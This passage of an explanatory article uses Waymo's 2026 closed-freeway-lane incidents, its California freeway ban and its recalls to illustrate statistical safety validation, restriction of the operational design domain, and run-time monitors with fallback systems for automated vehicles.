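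The incidents resumed in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November, according to the new recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

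California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, it called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier restrictions and corrections had not prevented further incidents. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, including those outside California. To return to the state's freeways, the company must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

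On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a permanent remedy. The other concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

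### Why the crash rate did not reveal the problem

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they don't raise its injury rate. But a failure can be dangerous even if it causes no harm the first few times, and with construction workers in the lane, the next one might be fatal. A validation test would therefore have to count entries into closed lanes rather than crashes.

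Waymo's published comparison with human drivers is for surface streets, and its human benchmark excludes freeway driving. So the 95% figure can be correct and still provide no evidence about closed freeway lanes.

Even on surface streets, the improvement varies. Crashes with any injury were 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles. The reduction was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections and 48% for those in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Serious injuries are so rare that some cities have too little data for a firm conclusion. In the three areas where Waymo had no serious-injury crashes, the rule of three gives these upper bounds:

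| Area | Driverless miles | Human benchmark, crashes per million miles | 95% upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for all three cities. The Los Angeles data show that its cars were safer than the benchmark, but in Atlanta, human drivers crashing at the benchmark rate would also have had no serious crash over the distance Waymo drove there about 15% of the time.

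The rule also helps judge a repair. Eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November is about one every four and a half days. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, a three-day period would have no incidents about half the time, even after a repair that did nothing. To be 95% confident of any improvement, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an incident while driving on freeways as much as before. It would have needed longer in practice, because the incidents came in clusters.

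It is harder to say how often the cars failed when they met a closed lane, because that requires knowing how many closures they handled correctly. It is also unclear whether uneven training data played any part. Waymo's recall report of 2 July doesn't mention training data, and one cause it gives, prioritising hazards wrongly, can occur even when a car recognises the cones. Whatever the cause, the case shows that a low average can coexist with a serious failure in one condition.

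The same pattern may have occurred with school buses. In November, US regulators opened an inquiry into whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

### Narrowing the operational design domain

When engineers can't show that a system is safe in some condition, they can stop using it in that condition. Waymo did this with freeways, and earlier in 2026 with floods. In April, one of its empty cars encountered an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles whose software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water, a defect described in NHTSA's letter to the company (2026). As an interim measure, Waymo restricted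 operations according to the weather.

Waymo stopped driving on freeways altogether because of a problem with closed lanes. A car can't avoid a condition it doesn't recognise, so the company has to exclude a broader one that the car can identify reliably. The map shows where the freeways are, but it may not show cones put out an hour ago. Similarly, a carmaker whose detector fails on unlit roads may have to exclude all night driving, because it is easier to establish when the sun sets than whether a road is lit.

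Excluding a condition also has drawbacks. The cars take other roads, where the risks differ, and some passengers will drive themselves. A condition can also begin mid-journey, so a van that isn't allowed to drive in fog still needs to respond sensibly when fog forms around it.

Sometimes a partial restriction is enough. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so a van that drives at half its usual speed at night needs a quarter of the distance to brake. The detector also has more time and more images to find a pedestrian, and a collision does less harm. But slow night driving is a new condition, so the carmaker has to test it.

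### Monitors and fallback systems

A run-time monitor checks the system while it is in use. A simple monitor compares measured quantities such as light or wind speed with the permitted ranges. A more elaborate one looks for inputs that differ from the training data. When either monitor raises an alarm, a fallback takes over, such as a simpler program, a remote operator or a controlled stop.

Suppose the detector fails in 5% of cases at night and a monitor raises the alarm in 90% of night cases. If the monitor's misses are independent of the detector's failures, both miss in 0.5% of night cases. But both may depend on the same camera. In the worst case, all the detector's failures fall within the 10% of cases that the monitor misses, and the rate of undetected failures stays at 5%.

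To reduce the failure rate from 5% to 0.1%, the monitor has to catch 98% of the detector's failures. By the rule of three, proving this means showing that the monitor catches all of 149 detector failures. At a failure rate of 5%, collecting that many takes about 2,980 night tests, nearly the same as the 2,995 the carmaker would need without a monitor. Adding a monitor can make the van safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to prove it unless the engineers have good reason to treat the detector's and monitor's errors as independent. A separate thermal camera would give them a better reason than a second network that uses the same images.

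False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be, because each needless stop inconveniences people and may cause a crash. If this monitor also raises an alarm in 1% of daytime cases, slightly more than half of all its alarms will occur during the day, because the van hardly ever drives at night.

The fallback needs testing in the condition where it will be used. The European Commission's regulation requires automated cars to detect when they are leaving their ODD and respond, if necessary by stopping safely. Stopping is reasonable on a quiet street but may be the most dangerous option in a freeway lane in fog. Waymo's June remedy included slowing down and requesting help from remote staff, both of which depended on the car detecting that it might be in a construction zone.

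A human driver or pilot can also serve as the fallback if they have enough time to take over and can see what the system missed. On the carmaker's unlit roads, the driver may not see the pedestrian on the verge either.
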